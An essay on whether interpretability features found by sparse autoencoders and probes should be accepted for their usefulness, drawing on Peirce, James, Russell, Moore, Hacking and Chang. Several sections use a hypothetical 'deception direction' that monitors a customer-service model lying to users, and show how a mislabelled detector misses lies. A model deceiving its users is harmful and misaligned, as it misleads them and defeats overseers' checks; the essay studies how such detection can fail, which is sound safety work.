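# Accepting Neural Network Features by Their Usefulness: Pragmatist Criteria and Their Limits

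## What a neural network feature is, and what it means to accept one

A feature is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as a language, a topic or an intention. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, states most of its explanations in terms of features, but its researchers have never agreed on what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats features as fundamental units of representation that can't be broken down into simpler factors. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede that satisfying formal definitions are elusive, but add that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. A pragmatist starts from that usefulness. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular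 feature may need only a good account of what it lets people do, rather than a general theory of features.

### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the network holds a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. A list of $m$ numbers is also an arrow in $m$-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions. The usual assumption is that the arrow is a sum of simpler arrows. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

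$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. If the features include "French text" and "mentions a dog", then for a French sentence about a dog, $h$ should have a large component from each of those two directions.

Networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. The smallest case has two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), sharing a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 is ambiguous, since it results both when neither is present and when both are. But if each feature turns up independently with a small probability $p$, the two coincide with probability $p^2$, so rare features can share space at little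 cost. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and it is a large part of the reason that researchers look for directions instead of neurons. (It isn't the only possible explanation. A rotation of the axes also makes neurons respond to mixtures, without any crowding.)

The word "feature" is also ambiguous in another way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the network, from the content, which is what the pattern stands for, such as a dog or French text. The dispute is about the vehicle and whether it has the content that researchers assign to it, not about whether things like dogs exist.

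### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. Given many activations labeled "French" or "not French", a linear probe finds a direction that separates the two groups.

Ablation means removing something from the activations, for instance by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. Shi and colleagues describe researchers who found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the network's prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, even though the neuron in the larger model detects French well enough.

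Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations, or subtracting one from them, while the network runs. For example, replacing the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction for refusal and $\alpha$ sets the strength, can make a model decline requests it would otherwise answer.

These operations support different claims, and people often confuse them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss an example in *Position*. A linear probe on BERT, an early language model, can identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. The probe had shown that the information was available, which is a weaker claim than that BERT used it. Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but the direction may mix several concepts or make the network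 compute in a way it normally doesn't.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that produces candidate features without labels. It has two parts:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to exactly zero. The decoder, on the right, tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that remain, using the columns of $D$ as its dictionary of directions; $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that training adjusts. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. In the classic version, training minimises

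$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The reconstruction term, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The sparsity term, $\|z\|_1$, adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, so it penalizes the SAE for using many latents or using them strongly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser $z$. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. For the French sentence about a dog, a good SAE might return two or three active latents and thousands of zeros. A researcher then reads other texts on which one of those latents is active, notices that they are all in French, and labels the latent "French".

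Calling that latent a feature of the network is a further step. Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" because the method has to establish whether the latents match the model's features.

### Why a latent may belong to the tool

The loss rewards faithful, sparse reconstruction but has no term for agreement with the network's own units. A dictionary can therefore do well on both faithfulness and sparsity even if it separates features in odd ways.

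Absorption is the clearest case. Suppose a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so both are present whenever that word appears. A dictionary that copied the network would use two latents at strength 1 and incur a sparsity penalty of 2. If the "short" latent's decoder direction also carries the S information, the S latent can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as exact, and the penalty falls to 1. This arithmetic assumes that the decoder's columns may grow in length, which many SAEs forbid, but Shi and colleagues describe the same effect in a real SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" was inactive on "short", and a latent for the word itself carried the first-letter information. Anyone who took the first latent's label literally would have been wrong about that word, although most examples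 would have seemed to fit it.

Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment with artificial data made of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. So when a larger SAE splits "dog" into a dozen kinds of dog, the split may be an effect of the loss rather than a distinction present in the network.

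The latents an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched latents across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions nearly coincided in both encoder and decoder. On Pythia 160M, a small research model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Some of the unshared latents seemed interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its match in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that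 an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

That is a fair reading of their result, though later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents mattered little, since switching them off did far less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. They also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAE's random seed therefore seems to affect which axes it finds within a region that is determined by the network.

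Stability is therefore some evidence in a latent's favour, but it isn't conclusive. The arithmetic of absorption doesn't depend on the seed, so an artefact of the loss could also recur in every run.

### Realism, instrumentalism and acceptance

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active when a model deceives its user, and a researcher calls it the deception feature. What does accepting this description commit someone to?

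Philosophers of science have argued over the same question about electrons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), a scientific realist holds that science aims at a literally true story of the world, and that accepting a theory means believing it to be true. A realist about the latent believes that the network contains a unit that represents deception, and that the SAE found it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a similar realist condition, that a valid explanation must name entities that are real to the best of anyone's knowledge, although it isn't clear that any test for the reality of features exists.

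An instrumentalist regards a theory as a tool for prediction and control, and does not take its claims about unobservable things literally. On this view, "deception feature" is shorthand for, roughly, a number that goes up on deceptive transcripts and that changes the output in certain ways when adjusted.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), which set out constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen agreed with realists that theories should be taken literally. A theory that posits electrons, for example, is true only if electrons exist. But he denied that accepting a theory requires believing all of it. In his sense, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. They also commit to keep working with the theory and to use its concepts to deal with new phenomena. Even the belief in empirical adequacy goes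 beyond the evidence, because it covers every actual observable event, including those that nobody has observed or ever will.

Others have applied van Fraassen's ideas to neural networks. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) require a simple stand-in model to reproduce an opaque model's behaviour on every available observation, and require its maintainers to repair it whenever it fails to match a new one. This requirement is weaker than van Fraassen's because it covers only the observations available so far. Joshi and colleagues apply the idea directly to SAEs, holding that one may use the latents for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

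The comparison with electrons is imperfect, because nobody can see an electron, but a researcher can print out every activation in a network. The researcher still has to infer whether a direction is one of the network's own units, and whether it stands for deception or for something that tends to accompany deception, such as talk of secrets.

The difference between accepting and believing matters in practice. A company might accept the deception latent as a way to choose transcripts for human review, after checking that it finds more deceptive transcripts than random selection would. Someone who believed that the latent is the model's representation of deception might also infer that the model is honest whenever the latent is inactive. The company's check doesn't support that inference, and the latent that failed to activate on "short" is a reason to distrust it.

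Researchers don't always distinguish the two. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to loose vocabulary, especially verbs like "encodes", rather than to bad experiments.

### The pragmatist criterion, and two meanings of "pragmatic"

Under a pragmatist criterion, we accept a feature for a stated purpose to the extent that relying on it lets us predict, steer, debug or detect something in the network's behaviour better than we could without it. Predicting means saying in advance what the network will do on a new input, for example that it will refuse. Steering means changing what it does. Debugging means finding the source of a failure, such as a feature that caused a wrong answer by responding to the wrong cue, and correcting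 the failure. Detecting means flagging when the network is in some state, such as writing something false despite having the information to identify it as false.

The sentence is an adaptation, not a quotation from any pragmatist. Williams and colleagues propose a similar criterion. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The criterion determines whether to accept a feature, but leaves open what, if anything, to believe about it beyond how useful it has been.

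The word "pragmatic" has two meanings in this debate. In philosophy, pragmatism is a view about meaning and truth, going back to Charles Peirce and William James, that ties the content of an idea to its practical consequences. If two SAE dictionaries supported exactly the same predictions and interventions, a pragmatist of this kind would see no real disagreement between them. The philosopher Hasok Chang has developed a position on the further question of whether success in use could also make a feature real. In interpretability research, "pragmatic" has come to mean choosing projects by their likely impact, a policy that Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind advocated in 2025.

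One can hold pragmatism as a philosophical view without adopting it as a research policy, and vice versa. A realist who thinks features are as real as cells might still fund only projects with a measurable payoff. A philosophical pragmatist might spend years on a toy network of no practical importance, asking only what follows from saying that it has one feature rather than another. Confusing the two does harm when a team picks a useful task, succeeds at it with some latent, and announces that it has found what the network really represents. The research policy gives a reason to attempt the task, but the claim about what the network represents needs a separate argument about truth.

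## Peirce and James on judging an idea by its consequences

The American philosophers Charles Peirce and William James both explained truth in terms of consequences. Peirce meant the results that investigators would get if they tested a claim for long enough, while James meant everything that people gain or lose by relying on it. The difference is easy to miss because a claim that survives testing is usually also good to rely on. It matters for neural network features because a company can benefit for years from using a direction in a network that has the wrong label.

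### Peirce's maxim

Peirce began *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) by criticizing logic textbooks, which called an idea clear if a person could recognize it and distinct if the person could also define it. He thought the textbooks stopped too early, since nobody learns anything new by analysing a definition. He added a higher grade of clearness and a rule for reaching it, which is to list all the effects we take a thing to have that could conceivably matter in practice. Peirce held that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object".

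The rule rests on Peirce's theory that to believe something is to have a habit of acting in certain ways on certain occasions. We act because of something we perceive, and we aim at a result that we can perceive. So if two people would act alike in all possible circumstances, however improbable, they hold the same belief, even if they express it differently and argue over the wording.

Peirce's simplest example is hardness. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. Calling that diamond soft, he wrote, would not be false, only a clumsy way of arranging the facts. This is difficult to believe, and it fits badly with his own insistence that improbable circumstances count. He later changed his mind, and in "Issues of Pragmaticism" (1905) he held that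 the diamond really would have resisted scratching, whether or not anyone tried.

The later view works better for networks. Suppose a direction would become active if a model lied about chemistry, but no user ever brings up chemistry. There is still a fact about what the direction would do, and a researcher can discover it by asking the model about chemistry.

Peirce also mocked a book on mechanics for stating that we understand the effects of force but not what force is. He thought that anyone who knows all the effects of force has nothing left to know about it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who knew everything a direction does, on every input and under every intervention, could not sensibly still wonder whether it "really" represents deception.

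### Truth as the end of inquiry

Peirce next applied the maxim to the idea of reality. He accepted the usual definition, that real things have their characteristics independently of what anybody thinks. But people can't use that definition to distinguish a belief in something real from a belief in a fiction, so Peirce looked at how scientific results converge. Some astronomers work out the speed of light from the transits of Venus, others from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists have several further methods. Their first figures may differ, but they converge as each investigator improves the method. Peirce therefore defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as whatever that opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen.

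Peirce allowed that everyone might accept an arbitrary opinion for as long as humanity lasts. Their agreement would not make it true, because investigation, if people carried it far enough, would lead to a different opinion.

Questions that nobody can investigate any more are a harder problem. The English philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Professor James' "Pragmatism"* (1908), imagined whist players who disagree about whether one of them held the seven of diamonds the week before. He either did or didn't, but if the pack no longer exists and nobody remembers, probably no one will ever verify which. Moore was arguing against James, but the case is just as awkward for Peirce, who could only reply that it is unphilosophical to assume that a meaningful question would remain unanswered if inquiry went on long enough. Peirce himself called this a hope. Researchers who study neural networks need it less,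 because they can run the same input again and measure what they neglected the first time, as long as somebody keeps the network and the text.

### James on what proves expedient

Peirce objected to what his would-be disciples made of his doctrine, according to *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* (1914), a doctoral thesis from the University of Illinois. James had developed the doctrine considerably. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* (1907), a public lecture, he accepted the dictionary definition of a true idea as one that agrees with reality, but argued that agreement can't always mean copying. People can close their eyes and picture the dial of a clock on the wall, but few can picture its works, and they still think truly about the clock.

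James proposed that a true idea leads somewhere worth going. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path, imagines a house at the end, and saves himself by following it. James concluded that the true is, in general, "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He meant expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because an idea that fits all the experience so far may not fit what comes next. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, was expedient for centuries. James called it true within the limits of that experience, but absolutely false. He described absolute truth as an ideal point on which all our temporary truths might one day converge.

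That ideal is close to Peirce's, but unlike Peirce, James would call a belief true today because it works well, and "be ready tomorrow to call it falsehood". For James, a theory works only if it fits both the truths people already hold and the new facts, and leads to something they can check by observation. Taste may decide only between theories that meet these conditions equally well.

James also observed that people accept most truths on credit, as they accept banknotes, without checking them. This is fine as long as somebody has verified them directly. Feature labels circulate in the same way. One team reads a few dozen texts and labels a feature "deception", and other teams build on that label without reading the texts.

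John Dewey, another early pragmatist, came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility". In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), he described inquiry as starting from a particular doubtful situation. If the inquiry resolves the doubt, people have a warrant to assert its conclusion, although later inquiry may overturn it. The term suits features fairly well, since a researcher can have a warrant for a feature's label even though later research may revise it.

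### The objections of Russell and Moore

Bertrand Russell criticized James in two essays, which he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). He argued that if a true belief is one that is useful to hold, then to find out whether a belief is true we must work out the consequences of holding it and of rejecting it, and judge which are better. Russell thought this was usually harder than answering the original question. For example, it is far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing this has done more good than harm.

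Russell also distinguished a criterion of truth from the meaning of truth. If a library's catalogue lists exactly the books on its shelves, it is a good criterion for whether the library has a book, but "the library has this book" still doesn't mean "the catalogue lists this book". Usefulness might also be a criterion of truth, but to show that it is, someone would need many cases in which they already knew the truth by other means. For features, that would require networks whose workings researchers already understand, and there are very few of those outside toy examples.

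The word "working" is ambiguous too. When scientists say that the law of gravitation works, they mean that the motions they calculate from it match the motions they observe. Russell pointed out that the law would work in this sense even if it were no help in navigation and satisfied nobody. In the pragmatists' sense, a belief works if holding it has good effects, including effects on people's emotions.

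Russell granted that there are few clear cases of useful false beliefs, but Moore thought there were plenty. For example, a man who believes his slow watch is right misses his train, which then crashes, so his false belief saves his life. There are also true beliefs that are no use to anyone, such as a belief about how many dots are on the back of a playing card that somebody has idly counted.

Moore decided that the phrase "in the long run" could not rescue James's theory. James had given no reason to think that false beliefs must eventually stop being useful, and many true beliefs do not last long enough to have a long run. Moore's example was his own belief that a certain book was on a certain shelf at about 10.15 one evening in December 1907. His most serious objection was that if a belief needs only to be useful to be true, then the belief that Professor James exists could be true even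 if he did not exist.

### Which replies succeed

In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James replied to Russell but declined to reply to Moore. He said Russell's objection about the popes misunderstood him, because nobody has to add up the benefits of a belief before holding it. For James, good consequences are the underlying motive for calling beliefs true, and only occasionally a sign that people consult. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it makes the definition much less helpful to someone who has to decide what to accept, because they need a sign to consult.

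Russell's objection is weaker for features than for his example of papal infallibility. He held that a useful criterion is easier to check than the thing it indicates. Usefulness meets that condition here, because a team can count how many deceptive transcripts a direction helps its reviewers find, while nobody has an agreed test for whether the direction is one of the network's own units. The advantage shrinks once we add James's qualification that an idea must be expedient "in the long run and on the whole". A benchmark score measures expediency in the short run and on one kind of task, and nobody can count the benefits of uses that haven't happened yet.

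James said that his critics were repeating a slander when they claimed he thought a belief that something exists could be true even if the thing didn't exist. He replied that when he says truly that something exists, it has to exist, and that its existence is often the only reason the belief works. This clears him of the absurd view but concedes most of what Russell and Moore wanted, because if a true belief needs a real object as well as good effects, then good effects are not enough to make it true. James made his reply less clear by adding that his belief that Shakespeare wrote the plays could be "perfectly true for me", even in the eyes of a critic who thinks Shakespeare didn't write them. There he seems to use "true" for what most people would call "believed".

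James also took back one of his examples. In 1907 he had suggested that belief in an Absolute, a single mind behind the universe, was true to the extent that it gave people a "moral holiday" from worry. Two years later he withdrew the suggestion and apologized for his unguarded language, with some sarcasm about his critics' lack of charity. He was right to drop it, since comfort is the kind of benefit that has least to do with whether a belief is correct.

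Moore's slow watch does little to threaten a theory about the long run, because a man who keeps trusting the watch will miss other trains, most of which will arrive safely. But Moore's general point still holds, since a false belief may happen to be useful for as long as anyone holds it. IAI's *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth* describes the usual story of this quarrel, in which James reduces truth to whatever is comforting, as a caricature. That seems right, given how much James demanded of a theory that works. Although Hasok Chang has since tried to rehabilitate James, Moore's objection defeats expediency as a definition of truth, but not as a reason to accept something for a purpose.

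Fifty years later, in *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) said more simply that pragmatists judge a belief true by its effects, whereas he judged an empirical belief true by its causes. A researcher can study both the effects and the causes of a direction in a network by asking what people can do with it and what activates it.

### Two tests for "this direction represents deception"

Neither Peirce nor James wrote about anything like a neural network, so any test for features based on their work is an extrapolation. In this example, deception means that a model misleads its user by asserting something it has the information to identify as false.

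A follower of Peirce would first ask what observable difference it makes whether the direction represents deception or something else, such as talk of secrets. The two claims lead to different expectations in some situations and not in others:

| Situation | If it represents deception | If it represents talk of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies about a delivery date in plain words | Active | Inactive |
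| The model accurately explains a confidentiality agreement | Inactive | Active |
| The model lies and asks the user to tell nobody | Active | Active |
| The model repeats a falsehood that it learned as fact | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the first two situations distinguish the claims, so more examples of the other two would not help decide between them. Steering can also distinguish them. Subtracting the direction should make the model more honest about delivery dates if the direction represents deception, but not if it represents only talk of secrets. Testing other interpretations requires other cases. For instance, if the direction might represent the topic of lying, a researcher could have the model write an honest summary of a novel about a con man.

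The next step is to see whether different investigators reach the same conclusion. One team could train a probe on labelled lies, another could search the latents of an SAE, and a third could look for a direction whose removal stops the model from lying. Each team would then judge the same set of new statements. If their verdicts converge as their methods improve, as measurements of the speed of light did, that is evidence for the claim. But the methods must be able to fail in different ways. If all the teams use the same collection of lies, and nearly every lie in it involves a secret, they may agree and still be wrong.

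A follower of James would record what happens when people rely on the claim. "On the whole" means that the record covers every use. It would count as a gain if reviewers find more lies with the direction's help, and as a loss if a manager sees that the direction is inactive and lets a dishonest model work unsupervised. "In the long run" means that the record continues as the users, the topics and the model change. Russell's point about the two senses of "working" suggests counting only benefits that come from correct expectations about the network. This would exclude the benefit of a label that reassures investors, which may be large but doesn't depend on the label being right.

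The two tests can give opposite answers. Imagine a company whose customer-service model produces 10,000 transcripts a month, 100 of them deceptive. Reviewers have time to read 500. A random sample would contain about 5 deceptive transcripts, but the reviewers read the 500 on which the direction is most active and find 80. The direction actually tracks talk of secrets, which accompanies most of this model's lies. The company uses the direction only for this purpose, and the pattern holds for three years, until the company retires the model.

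The claim that the direction represents deception did well by James's test, because it worked in the only use anyone made of it, for as long as anyone used it. By Peirce's test the claim is false, because any investigator who tried the confidentiality agreement and the plain lie about the delivery date would have found the direction active on the agreement and inactive on the lie. The claim is false even though nobody at the company tried them, just as the diamond is hard even though nobody scratched it.

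James could answer by invoking his 1909 requirement that the object must exist and agreeing with Peirce that the claim is false, but then its usefulness would no longer decide the question. Or he could call the claim true within the borders of the company's experience, like Ptolemy's astronomy. That is reasonable if the company knows where the borders are. If it used the direction on a model that drafts contracts, where confidential matters come up constantly, the reviewers would spend their time reading honest transcripts. Even in customer service, the reviewers missed 20 deceptive transcripts a month, which were among the 9,500 that nobody read.

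Suppose instead that every investigation confirms that a direction represents deception, but the direction is active only on lies so blatant that reviewers catch them from the text alone. A follower of Peirce would accept the claim as true. James would not have called it false, but competent reviewers would have no use for it, and he thought that truths without a present use could wait in "cold-storage" until somebody needed them.

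## Chang and Hacking on when a useful entity counts as real

James conceded in 1909 that a belief that something exists can be true only if the thing does exist. This leaves open how to tell what exists, especially when nobody can see it. The philosopher Ian Hacking offered a practical test in his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, later developed it into a general account of reality and truth. Both judge whether an entity is real by what people can do with it. Chang adds that their success must depend on the entity being what they take it to be, a condition that matters a great deal for neural network features.

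### Hacking's test

Hacking describes a Stanford experiment in which physicists looked for electric charges smaller than an electron's. They changed the charge of a superconducting niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded about these particles, "If you can spray them, then they're real."

Hacking states the test more carefully in the book's last chapter, *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983). J. J. Thomson measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio almost as soon as he discovered the particle in 1897, and later physicists learned enough about what electrons do to build devices that use them. For Hacking, the electron ceased to be hypothetical once physicists could use it systematically to manipulate other parts of nature. Physicists must therefore be able to use electrons as a tool for doing something else, as well as do something to them.

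Hacking's main example is PEGGY II, an electron gun that produced electrons with their spins aligned. Physicists used it to show that one of the fundamental forces distinguishes left from right. The gun's designers relied on electrons from the start, using a few basic facts about them that Hacking called "home truths". As Sidzińska explains in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, Hacking based his case for the existence of electrons on this reliance, not on the gun's success. He added that the gun would still work even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons. He was therefore a realist about electrons but not about theories, a position known as entity realism.

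Critics reply that home truths are themselves bits of theory, and that no one can manipulate some real things, such as distant stars. The point about stars is easy to answer, because Sidzińska treats manipulation as sufficient, but not necessary, to show that something is real. A more serious objection is that people seem to have manipulated things that don't exist. Chang accepts the critics' examples but concludes that the things manipulated were real.

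### Chang's generalisation

Chang's *Pragmatic Realism* (2016) starts from activities instead of theories. An epistemic activity is a set of mental or physical operations that people carry out, following recognizable rules, to produce or improve knowledge. Examples include measuring a temperature and extracting DNA from cells. Such activities usually serve wider aims. A laboratory might extract DNA to find out what a gene does or to make a vaccine. Chang calls a set of activities that work together toward such aims a system of practice. In Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, chemists combined experiments and measurements to learn what substances are made of and how they react.

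An activity has operational coherence if its parts fit together in a way that achieves its aim. Chang, in *Realism for Realistic People*, gives the examples of riding a bicycle, which takes skilful bodily coordination, and running GPS, which combines many technologies and theories. Operational coherence is different from logical consistency. Ibarra Santacruz (2026), in *Realismo activista revisitado*, points out that GPS draws on Newtonian mechanics, quantum mechanics and relativity, which do not form one consistent picture of the world.

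The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. Most readers take the ship's planks to stand for beliefs that support one another. Chang suggests thinking about an actual boat, whose repairs are coherent if they keep it afloat. The sailors set the aim, but whether the boat is watertight doesn't depend on what they agree on.

Chang's criterion for reality builds on this. In 2016 he proposed that we should count an entity as real if people use it in a coherent epistemic activity that relies on its existence and on the basic properties by which they identify it. In *Reality* (2022), a chapter of *Realism for Realistic People*, he made reality a matter of degree. In this version, an entity is real to the extent that people can perform coherent activities by "relying significantly on its existence and its properties". The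 more numerous and varied these activities are, the more real the entity is.

Chang (2022) defines truth in much the same way. In *Truth*, he says that a proposition is true to the extent that people can perform operationally coherent activities by relying on it. This definition covers what he calls primary truths, which don't rest on the truth of other propositions. An example from his earlier paper shows why truth might come in degrees. Nineteenth-century chemists held that carbon has valency 4, meaning that a carbon atom forms four bonds. Relying on this, they worked out the structures of many molecules. They could also replace the hydrogen in methane with chlorine one step at a time, and the process ended after exactly four steps. But they could not explain carbon monoxide, in which carbon is joined to a single oxygen atom. For Chang, the successes constitute the truth of the statement,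 and carbon monoxide marks a limit to it.

Chang defines truth this way because he thinks the usual alternative, correspondence to the world, is a metaphor. Nobody can compare a theory with the world the way an artist compares a drawing with its subject, because our only access to the world is through more theories and experiments. Chang therefore reverses the traditional realist's explanation that GPS works because the theories behind it are roughly true. He says that we call the theories true because activities like GPS rely on them and succeed.

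This leaves what Chang calls the problem of impostor propositions, in which a belief accompanies a successful activity without contributing to it. To test whether a belief contributes, Chang would deny it and see whether the activity can still achieve its aim. Physicists can solve Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism while denying that there is an ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Their success therefore doesn't support the ether, even though Maxwell relied on it when he built the model that led him to the equations. Chang says this check is just John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator changes one factor, holds the rest fixed, and looks for a change in the result.

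### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought combustible things contained and released as they burned. They thought metals contained it too, and that a metal that lost its phlogiston became a calx, now called an oxide. A calx that regained phlogiston would become a metal again.

Joseph Priestley used phlogiston theory with great success. In the 1770s he turned a calx back into metal in an enclosed space, expecting the calx to draw phlogiston out of the air. Air without phlogiston should readily absorb it from anything combustible, and Priestley did obtain a gas in which things burned exceptionally well, which Lavoisier later named oxygen. Priestley also thought that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was pure phlogiston, so he correctly predicted that a calx heated in it would turn back into metal.

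Priestley seems to have sprayed phlogiston, which would make it real by Hacking's test. Chang accepts this and holds that phlogiston was real within the domain where chemists used it successfully. If someone objects that we know phlogiston isn't real, Chang asks how we know. He makes similar claims for caloric, the supposed substance of heat, which William Herschel thought he was directing onto a thermometer when he discovered infrared radiation in 1800. He also includes orbitals, which modern chemists rely on constantly even though quantum mechanics, taken literally, does not allow individual electrons to occupy separate orbitals.

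Chang (2017), in *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?*, concludes from such cases that judgments about what is real are internal to a system of practice. On his pluralist view, we should accept many kinds of things as real, even if they belong to systems whose concepts don't translate into one another. Chang (2022), in *Realism*, describes realism as a commitment to learn as much as possible, which for him means scientists should pursue several lines of inquiry at once.

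Chang draws some support from the philosopher Roberto Torretti, who pointed out that physicists mix theories that contradict each other. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory accounts for 530 arcseconds of the rotation per century. Physicists derive the remaining 43 from general relativity, in a calculation that ignores the 530. The example shows only that two incompatible theories can be useful for the same problem, since someone who thinks one of them is false but accurate enough for the purpose can add the same two figures.

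The case for phlogiston is also weaker than Chang suggests. Sidzińska notes that entity realists may deny that anyone ever manipulated phlogiston. On this view, Priestley manipulated hydrogen and misdescribed it, and Chang's own test for impostors seems to support this reading. A follower of Lavoisier who denied that phlogiston exists could heat a calx in hydrogen, get the same metal, and explain that the hydrogen had removed oxygen from the calx. Chang could reasonably reply that Priestley relied on phlogiston for a different activity, predicting the result. But then the reality of phlogiston depends on whether we describe the activity as making metal or as predicting that metal will appear, and the same difficulty arises with features.

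Chang may not mean what other people mean by "real". Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, argues that entity realism is viable only as part of a pragmatic view that deflates the notions of reality and existence. Chang would probably agree, since he thinks the inflated notions are useless. But if, on the deflated notion, "phlogiston is real" means roughly that activities relying on phlogiston succeed, then its reality can't explain why they succeed.

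Ibarra Santacruz presses this point with the example of poisonous plants. Long before people had words or theories for poison, they learned which plants to avoid. Those plants could harm people however they classified things, and the habit of avoiding them succeeded because it fitted that fact. Ibarra Santacruz concludes that the world has some organization of its own, which makes certain practices work and others fail. One can accept this without supposing that science will ever fully describe that organization.

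### Whether coherence is evidence

Chang admits that coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Someone may strike a match perfectly and have a gust of wind put it out, or hold a match next to its box and have lightning set it alight. Yet Chang also says that the only way to verify coherence, in the end, is to see whether the activity achieves its aim. One critic objects that coherence is tied too loosely to success to be strong evidence that anyone has understood anything correctly.

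The critic's best example involves DAPI, a dye that biologists use to locate the nucleus of a cell. DAPI binds to DNA, mainly where it is rich in the bases A and T, and glows blue under a microscope. A biologist who believed that DAPI binds to the membrane around the nucleus would be wrong. But a typical cell keeps its DNA inside an intact nucleus for about 23 hours of a 24-hour cycle, so she would still find the nucleus about 95% of the time by relying on that belief. By Chang's definition, her false belief therefore seems to be true to a considerable extent.

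Chang could answer that her belief is an impostor, because she could give it up and still find nuclei. But she doesn't need the true belief, that the dye binds to A and T, either, since she is finding nuclei without it. For this one activity, the test rules out both beliefs and gives no reason to prefer the true one.

The critic proposes to repair Chang's account by tying coherence to systematic success. An activity would count as coherent only if the conditions under which people perform it reliably bring about the aim. Lighting a match requires oxygen, friction and a dry match. Someone who suspects that it also requires a lucky green shirt can test this by changing the shirt. Freak gusts and lightning would no longer affect whether the activity counts as coherent, because they are not regular conditions. The critic also wants people to judge each activity together with the rest of its system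 of practice. The belief that DAPI binds equally well to all DNA is harmless when the aim is to find nuclei, but a biologist who relies on it to stain DNA rich in the letters C and G will fail.

The second of these changes matters more. The first, requiring systematic success, makes coherence necessary and sufficient for success largely by definition, and it would not reveal the biologist's false belief about the membrane, because she succeeds quite systematically. Somebody has to try an activity in which the two beliefs lead to different results, such as staining DNA that has no membrane around it. The mislabelled direction that tracked talk of secrets was a similar case.

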